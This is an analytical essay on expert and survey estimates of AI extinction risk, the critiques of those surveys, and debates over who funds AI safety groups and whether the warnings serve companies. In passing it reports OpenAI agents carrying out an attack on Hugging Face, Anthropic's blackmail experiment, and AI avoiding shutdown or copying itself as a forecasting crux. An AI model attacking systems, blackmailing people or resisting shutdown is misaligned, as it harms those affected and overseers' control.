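Experts' probability estimates are most reliable when the experts soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters give a chance of rain every day, so anyone can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they said 30%. AI researchers get no such feedback on extinction, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting what companies and armies will do with it. A survey of researchers can't measure the risk, but it can show what they believe, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody who understands the technology is worried.

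Agreement is weaker evidence when people have copied each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a standard survey question. It says the models were probably echoing published polls of experts. Experts read those polls too, so their agreement may also be partly copied.

Estimates also change as people pass them on. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly, but the summary at the top attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which ends several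 years sooner.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reported two higher estimates from the same weeks. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't sensibly be averaged with Hubinger's because they are answers to different questions. Irving was also one of twelve current and former laboratory employees interviewed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had found the interviewees through its own contacts and that they were not a representative sample.

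### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, which published Hadshar's review of the evidence, has tried to do better by writing to everyone in a defined population. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied.

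The best-known question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers wrote three versions of it and assigned them at random, so that they could see how much the wording mattered. In 2023 the answers were:

| What respondents had to consider | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
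| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", with no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The last row is odd, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but similar groups gave the narrower event a higher probability. A difference between 5% and 10% in these surveys may therefore mean very little.

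AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

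People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median a long way. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% said 10% or more. If two dozen of those had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, so it would be misleading to say that researchers' fears have doubled. A more secure finding is that about 760 people who publish at the main AI conferences put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or higher.

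The same respondents disagreed about the best pace for AI development. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

These answers were already more than 18 months old when they appeared. AI Impacts also thought its sample probably contained too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

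### Extinction or disempowerment?

Campaigners often present the survey results as estimates of extinction alone. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". That 10% covered extinction *or* permanent and severe disempowerment, and disempowerment might leave billions of people alive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) made the same mistake by reporting the mean of 14.4% as an "extinction risk", although it warned in the same passage that people mean different things by "doom".

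Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, discussed this problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She had chosen the broader wording to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity. She admitted that nobody could tell how much of the probability respondents had assigned to literal extinction, and said there was some evidence that it was a small part. An accurate version of Scher's sentence would include these qualifications, which would make it longer and less frightening.

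Other questions were even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, their even-chance date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so 56 years is a very long gap, and Portfolio reported that the researchers could not fully explain it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cited a similar gap in the 2023 survey as an example of how strongly framing affects such answers.

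Karger and colleagues found a still larger effect in an experiment. They gave some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000), then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

Grace doubted that this undermined her results. She argued that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001%, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would answer 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave far higher figures, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny ones. Those are good points, and nobody has shown that the lower numbers are more accurate. But if people's answers change so much depending on the examples they have just read, they probably don't have a definite number in mind.

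### Who asked, and who answered

When the 2023 results made headlines, several researchers said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, had read the questions and declined to take part. He said they asked how much people should worry instead of carefully analysing the risks. Some questions also told respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment did not, so that assumption doesn't explain their results.

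Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen. Leaving out the mechanism was reasonable, because the question was meant to cover every route to extinction, but it means readers can't tell whether a respondent who said 10% was thinking of a runaway superintelligence, a war or an engineered virus.

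Critics also objected to the funding. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both fund work on existential risk. Grace told Scientific American that such criticism was probably hard to head off, and said she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. She later added that money for such surveys was easy to find, so there was little reason to please any funder. Much of the money went to respondents, who got about $50 each so that people other than enthusiasts would reply.

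This is a decent answer to the suspicion that somebody biased the results, but it doesn't address funders' influence over which surveys exist. A donor who cares about extinction pays for surveys about extinction, and newspapers then report on extinction, even if none of the answers are biased. On the other hand, half of the respondents had to consider everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

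The most serious criticism concerns the 85% of invited researchers who didn't reply in 2023. If worried people were more likely to take part, the answers would overstate the field's concern. Grace replied that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to be activists, and their median estimate was also 5%.

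That last check is persuasive evidence that worried activists did not produce the result. But it also weakens the case for treating the result as expertise. People who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same median answer as the whole group, and those who had thought about it a lot gave only similar or somewhat higher numbers. Any special knowledge the respondents used did not come from studying this question.

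*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a strongly self-selected sample, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. They answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their average before the event was 50.5%, far higher than that of AI Impacts' respondents. The AI Impacts sample may be skewed in the opposite direction too, since Dietterich and others disliked the questions and didn't take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people who get fewer emails, and complained that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

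### The survey with the opposite headline

A team at University College London asked researchers a simpler question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the replies, answered the title question with "our survey suggests not". Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%, while existential risk got 3.4%.

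The results table has an unlabelled total of 3,718, which must be the number of people who answered, not the number of concerns they mentioned. The percentages add up to about 137%, and they would add up to 100% if they were shares of all the concerns mentioned. Many people therefore mentioned more than one concern. About 126 people raised existential risk.

An open question has an advantage over AI Impacts' method because it doesn't prompt people to think of extinction. But it records what comes to mind first, which is often not the worst thing a person believes could happen. Many drivers, if asked what worries them most about driving, would mention traffic or the price of petrol, though nearly all of them know that people die on the roads. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance expects it not to happen, and may reasonably worry more about the misinformation they see every day.

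Sorting the replies also involves judgment. The team put "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories from existential risk, though AI Impacts would count some of those fears as existential risk. Even if nobody mentioned more than one of the three, they would total only 8.4%, so Karanam was right that such fears are not what most researchers think of first. But her title also implies that people who named something else are unconcerned, and nobody asked them whether they were. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, also put the response rate at only 4%.

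The surveys agree on the order of researchers' concerns. In AI Impacts' 2024 results, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the website Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century a chance of at least 10%, but respondents most often ranked malicious use by people as the top danger.

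### Putting sceptics and worriers in a room

The Forecasting Research Institute instead had people with opposing views argue. Its tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute reported that 169 people took part, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on various catastrophic risks. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, with rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

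Months of discussion brought the AI experts and superforecasters no closer to agreement. By the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so differences in who took part may explain part of the gap. But superforecasters' records come from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and neither group has had feedback on a forecast of extinction.

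In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes eleven worried participants, mostly experts on AI, and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

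One of the most important events they identified was an independent evaluator, such as METR, reporting that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would raise their estimates if this happened, and the worried group would lower theirs if it had not happened by 2030. The attack on Hugging Face fell short of this. The participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, because most of their disagreement was about what would happen later. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included collapses in population or well-being, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%.

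Both groups expected AI to go badly wrong with substantial probability over a long enough period. They disagreed about whether it could happen this century and how hard it is to kill everybody. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the sceptics were complacent or the others hysterical.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, so they don't give low estimates for every AI risk. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reported that the panel's experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 2.4%. Both groups roughly doubled their estimates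 when told to assume rapid AI progress. The gap between the groups is much smaller than in 2022, but the institute recruited different experts, so this isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

Even specialists in forecasting can misreport what a survey question measured. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. A critic who posts as titotal found that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later *say* that this scenario fitted best. The institute corrected its report, according to a note under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

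### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think not. In a 2024 essay titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons which those who disagree can examine.
2. A probability can supply such a reason if it comes from the frequency of similar past events, as an insurer's does. AI extinction has no suitable reference class.
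3. It can also come from a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid, but nobody has such a theory of AI.
4. That leaves personal judgment. We can trust a forecaster's judgment if they have a good record on similar questions, but nobody can build up a record on events this rare.
5. Governments should therefore not base policy on these estimates, and should prefer measures that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or small.

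The fourth step is the strongest. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance of seeing no disasters is 37% if the first forecaster is right and about 90% if the second is. If none happens, the result therefore favours the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5, and no one has anything like a hundred comparable tests for extinction.

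Grace answers that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes down a number. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and would rather they led to more careful analysis than that governments acted on the exact figures.

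She is right that leaving out the number doesn't remove the bet. But that doesn't make the survey's number a good one, and writing "10%" can give a guess more authority than it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative works well for cheap measures with other benefits, such as protecting whistleblowers or improving defences against pandemics. Forecasts can help to choose among them. In another of the institute's studies, summarised by Longterm Wiki, the median expert thought certain AI abilities would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI models could bring the risk back down almost to 0.3%. Those steps would be sensible even if both percentages were badly wrong.

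A pause is a harder case, because it would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out to be small. Suppose again that a one-year pause cuts the risk of everyone dying by a tenth, but leads to either 600,000 or 12 million deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. The pause would prevent about 960,000 expected deaths at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, and 160 million at the worried group's 20%. Both groups should support it if the delay leads to 600,000 deaths, though the sceptics only narrowly. If it leads to 12 million, the worried group should still support it but the sceptics should oppose it.

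## Does the money behind the warnings discredit them?

Most of the groups that warn of extinction from AI depend on donations from a few people with technology fortunes, and two of the largest donors were early investors in Anthropic. Critics conclude that the groups issue these warnings because they are paid to. Many of the grants are public, so readers can check much of the funding themselves.

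### Who pays

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but that total also covers global health and animal welfare. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count many of the same dollars twice.

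Redwood Research depends heavily on this money. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million when Redwood was new, and later another $10.7 million over 18 months. Good Ventures lists a further $1.1 million for work with outside researchers. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the largest grant, $36 million, came in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Redwood and groups like it clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

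The table compares Redwood with some other recipients. The sums for Palisade Research and FAR.AI, which study how AI systems misbehave, come from grant texts copied in Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research* and *FAR.AI*. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the commitment to a group called Resolution, Coefficient's largest AI research grant so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are from Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to the recipients.

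| Recipient | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million commitment |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | about $57 million in the grants above |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | $28.7 million over three years |
| Palisade Research | Coefficient Giving | $2.1 million in 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund | more than $2 million in 2025 |
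| AI Policy Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million in 2025 |
| Encode AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.5 million in 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute depends less on these two funders. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million.

There are also financial ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

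### Donations from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three ways this wealth could become donations. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff have pledged shares to charity, and the company matches these gifts, in some cases three to one. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, but according to Anthropic's filing with the regulator, these promises are revocable and not legally binding.

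Excluding the founders' share, the commitments were worth roughly $144 billion on 23 November. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody has said how much will go to groups concerned with extinction. Even 1% would be $1.4 billion, 40 times Redwood's largest grant.

Pirate Wires expected many of the newly rich to give through Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy, another funder with roots in effective altruism. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much it would receive.

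Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would lose a great deal if governments halted AI development, so a nonprofit that hoped for their gifts would have a reason to go easy on Anthropic and avoid asking for a halt. This is the opposite of critics' usual complaint, that such money pays for alarm. Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. Within the movement, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks many people risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

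### Paying for an audience

Until recently, donors mostly paid to persuade officials and academics, but some groups now pay to reach the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. ControlAI has worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

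The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output concerned AI's effects on society. Creators did not have to reach a particular conclusion, and a video about automation at work would have met the condition.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says the public knows far too little about the danger and gets much of its information from creators. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions. The sponsorship bought his audience's attention, which is mostly what sponsors pay for, but evidently not his agreement, since he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

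American consumer law requires creators to disclose that a company paid them to praise its product, but federal election rules have no such general requirement for people paid to spread a political message. A sponsor's name on a video is useful, but viewers would learn more if they also knew whether the sponsor had approved the script.

Campaigners also test their wording. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, reported in 2023 that the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory had surveyed the public to find out which phrases and arguments raised the most concern or support for strict rules. Health departments do the same before an anti-smoking campaign. Such testing is harmless when all the descriptions being compared are accurate, but an inaccurate one can score higher because it frightens people more.

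Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told a Berkeley event for creators that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title would not have known that the experiment was staged. The new title comes closer to FUD than anything in the grant records, and it needed no sponsor, since frightening titles attract views.

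The message tests are some evidence against the idea that these groups want only to scare people. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. A group that wanted to cause as much alarm as possible would therefore talk about jobs. Campaigners who keep talking about extinction probably believe the risk is real, though they may be wrong.

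### Checking the investigations

Accounts of a hidden network predate the events of 2026. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, drew on Weiss-Blatt's map of funders and recipients. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

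The accusation spread quickly after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, written for Fox News, presented Moskovitz's connections as helping to drive what critics call a coordinated campaign. Two days later Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argued in the Washington Examiner that the company's allies stood behind supposedly independent organisations. If "allies" means early investors who also fund such groups, the records support him, but they don't show that Anthropic decides what the groups say.

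The complaint has some force in journalism. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) pointed out that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the Guardian and other newsrooms. Readers of an article by a Tarbell fellow should be told who helped pay for it, just as they should if the money came from a chip manufacturer.

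The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case. It claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown. It traced grants, former jobs, forum accounts, marriages and past relationships among the people involved.

Some of its claims are wrong or misleading. It said that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of several co-founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark is its president. It said that 1,200 agents colluded in the Hugging Face incident, but METR counted about 700 that joined the attack. It said that the employees' letter called on the government to slow AI down, but the signers had asked for the means to do so if it became necessary. It also stressed that Anthropic ranked high among the contributors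 to Ted Lieu, a congressman who introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But companies can't legally donate to candidates for Congress, so such rankings add up gifts from employees and employee-funded committees. Lieu had also been proposing AI laws since 2023.

The evidence about Coxon is better. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his announcement from an account less than a week old. Wilcox added that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. So somebody had planned the publicity, but people with a story to tell often brief a newspaper in advance, and a planned announcement can be sincere.

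Staff at Encode AI and other advocacy groups shared Coxon's thread within minutes, which could mean they knew it was coming. Amuse on X emphasised that Tallinn's fund supports some of these groups, but conceded that no document shows him directing a post. Fortune (2026) attributed the thread's reach to the public mood. When Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, there was not yet a backlash against data centres to help spread his warning, as there was by September 2026.

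The connections found in all these investigations are very weak evidence of coordination, because a handful of donors pay for most of the field. Almost any two organisations in it will share a funder, a former employee or a friend, whether or not they have coordinated anything. Emails in which organisations agreed on a message, or grants that required one, would be much stronger evidence.

Spending totals can also mislead. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the New York Post used a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, as evidence that "doomers" had been spending a fortune. The report said that a network centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion, and that it had given $611 million to political candidates, political groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy called the Post's account deceptive.

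If the report's $611 million is part of its $5.9 billion, it makes up only about 10% of that total, and about 90% went to other things. Coefficient's known causes include malaria, poverty and the treatment of farm animals. The $611 million itself combines election donations with laboratory research, so it doesn't show how much anybody spent on warning the public about extinction. A fair headline figure would have been about a tenth as large, which is still a lot of money.

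### Money on the other side

The Post quoted Nathan Leamer on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political committee that backs pro-AI candidates and campaigns against supporters of regulation. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the committee with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

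How far Leading the Future represents OpenAI is disputed, much as Coefficient's influence over its grantees is. Obsolete quoted Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, as saying that congressional offices regularly describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. OpenAI's defenders reply that people should judge the company by its own public statements. Brockman's role is documented, but neither his money nor what congressional staff believe proves that OpenAI instructs the committee.

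Industry money also supports regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Pigman, in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, treats the contest between the opposing committees as an extension of the companies' rivalry. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the large sums going to both camps have polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights.

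In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated the attacks on AI safety groups after Coxon's resignation. Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm or the White House, and Johnston saw signs of a concerted campaign.

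His evidence has some of the same problems as the Stanford Review's. People who already agreed with each other would also have posted more in a week when many people were arguing about AI. Because he found the accounts by searching for the attacks, his figures can't show what share of the criticism came from the industry. He acknowledged that safety groups are well funded and that some of the loudest critics have no known connection with AI companies. Readers who reject the Stanford Review's inference from timing have the same reason to reject his, but the documented donations are still evidence in both cases.

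### What Redwood's grant can show

Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient funds Redwood, Coefficient's founders invested in Anthropic, and the investigation embarrassed Anthropic's main rival. All three facts are documented, and a critic might say they make Redwood's findings worthless.

Suppose an evaluator with no stake in the outcome would report serious misbehaviour 90% of the time if it had happened, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The report has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a reader who began at even odds should be 90% sure after reading it. Now suppose a funder's expectations tempt the evaluator to exaggerate, so that it would also report misbehaviour 60% of the time when there was none. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the reader should be only 60% sure. If the evaluator would say the same thing whatever had happened, the ratio is 1 and the report should leave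 the reader at 50%.

At worst, this kind of bias can make a report worthless. Critics commit the genetic fallacy when they go further and treat the report's funding as evidence that nothing happened.

Readers also don't have to rely only on Redwood's word. Hugging Face reported the break-in, and OpenAI, which chose the investigators, admitted that its agents had carried out the attack, although it had strong reasons to play this down. The investigators' explanation of *why* the agents did it has the weakest support, because it depends on judgment about what the agents wrote. But an evaluator paid to spread fear would be unlikely to conclude that the agents were mainly curious about the scoring.

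The grant justifies asking Redwood to state its funding next to its findings, and asking a team with different funders to go through the same records. It also means that Redwood, FAR.AI and Palisade shouldn't count as three fully independent sources when they agree, because one donor helped choose all three. The funding doesn't weaken arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The Singularity Institute was making that argument long before Coefficient's millions of dollars in funding.

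## Do extinction warnings serve AI companies or crowd out present harms?

AI companies sell the technology that they warn could cause extinction, and critics usually explain these warnings in one of three ways. The marketing hypothesis holds that the warnings make the product seem powerful, since customers who think a model could end civilisation will assume it can also handle ordinary business tasks. The regulatory-capture hypothesis holds that the warnings justify rules that the largest companies can afford to follow and their competitors can't. The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention, and eventually laws and money, away from harms that AI is already causing.

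Critics often make these charges together, but each predicts something different. A company that uses warnings as marketing should aim them at customers and investors, encourage its staff to join in, and stop when they start to cost it sales. A company that wants to capture its regulators should support bills, especially ones that burden its rivals more. If the distraction hypothesis is right, bias, job losses and deepfakes should get less attention when extinction gets more, even if everyone who gives the warning is sincere.

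### Danger as advertising

The investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. The law professor Ryan Calo had made the case more carefully in Undark three years earlier. He knew many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement and thought most were sincere. But he also called doomsaying "great marketing", because businesses and governments that believe AI is so powerful will fear being left behind without it.

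Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) describes Sam Altman warning electricity companies in the summer of 2026 about an AI attack on the grid while offering them OpenAI's products. Security firms have long sold their services this way, and it works because the seller also has the remedy. Warnings about extinction are much harder to use as a sales pitch. A power company that hears about hackers using AI has a reason to buy defensive software, but one that hears OpenAI might lose control of its own models has a reason to keep them away from the grid.

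Investors may react differently from customers, because they are buying a share of what the technology may become. Salon suspected that talk of world-ending breakthroughs helps companies that are not yet profitable. This is plausible, although investors also dislike lawsuits, bans and pauses. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, pointed out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril took this as a sign of how new the AI industry's approach is. It is also a reason to doubt that the approach works, since other dangerous industries have had decades to try it.

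The marketing hypothesis is strongest in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company set up a consortium called Project Glasswing to help the security industry prepare. Kherroubi Garcia compared this to "vapourware", a product that a firm announces to put customers off a rival's and then delivers late or never. Microsoft paid an estimated $275 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of using vapourware and FUD against a competing operating system, DR-DOS. He argued that Anthropic's version is to advertise the danger of its own product.

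Restricting the model did bring Anthropic attention, and many firms would pay for a model that can find security flaws. But Anthropic also gave up whatever it would have earned by selling the model to everyone. Outsiders could also test its claim, because the people who maintain a browser can check whether a reported flaw is real. IBM's salespeople were careful not to tell customers anything so definite. Kherroubi Garcia's objection is stronger against the conclusion he thinks Anthropic wants people to draw, because thousands of genuine flaws would show that the model is powerful without showing that Anthropic should decide who gets to use it.

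### Rules that shut out competitors

In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. A year later The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* made the accusation in more detail. It argued that only rich, established companies could easily meet the rules Amodei wants, and that Anthropic's most serious long-term competition may come from open models, which anyone can download and run.

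Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial motive for extinction warnings, because a law that held back open models would be worth a great deal to them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cited a September 2026 report in which Mozilla put the best open models a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The open models are also cheaper, and many are Chinese.

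However, the largest companies have mostly fought proposed laws. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the AI safety community, gives examples from the debate over the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly calling for regulation. Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document on how to rewrite it. Members of the European Parliament held two-thirds of their 2023 meetings about AI with companies and trade associations.

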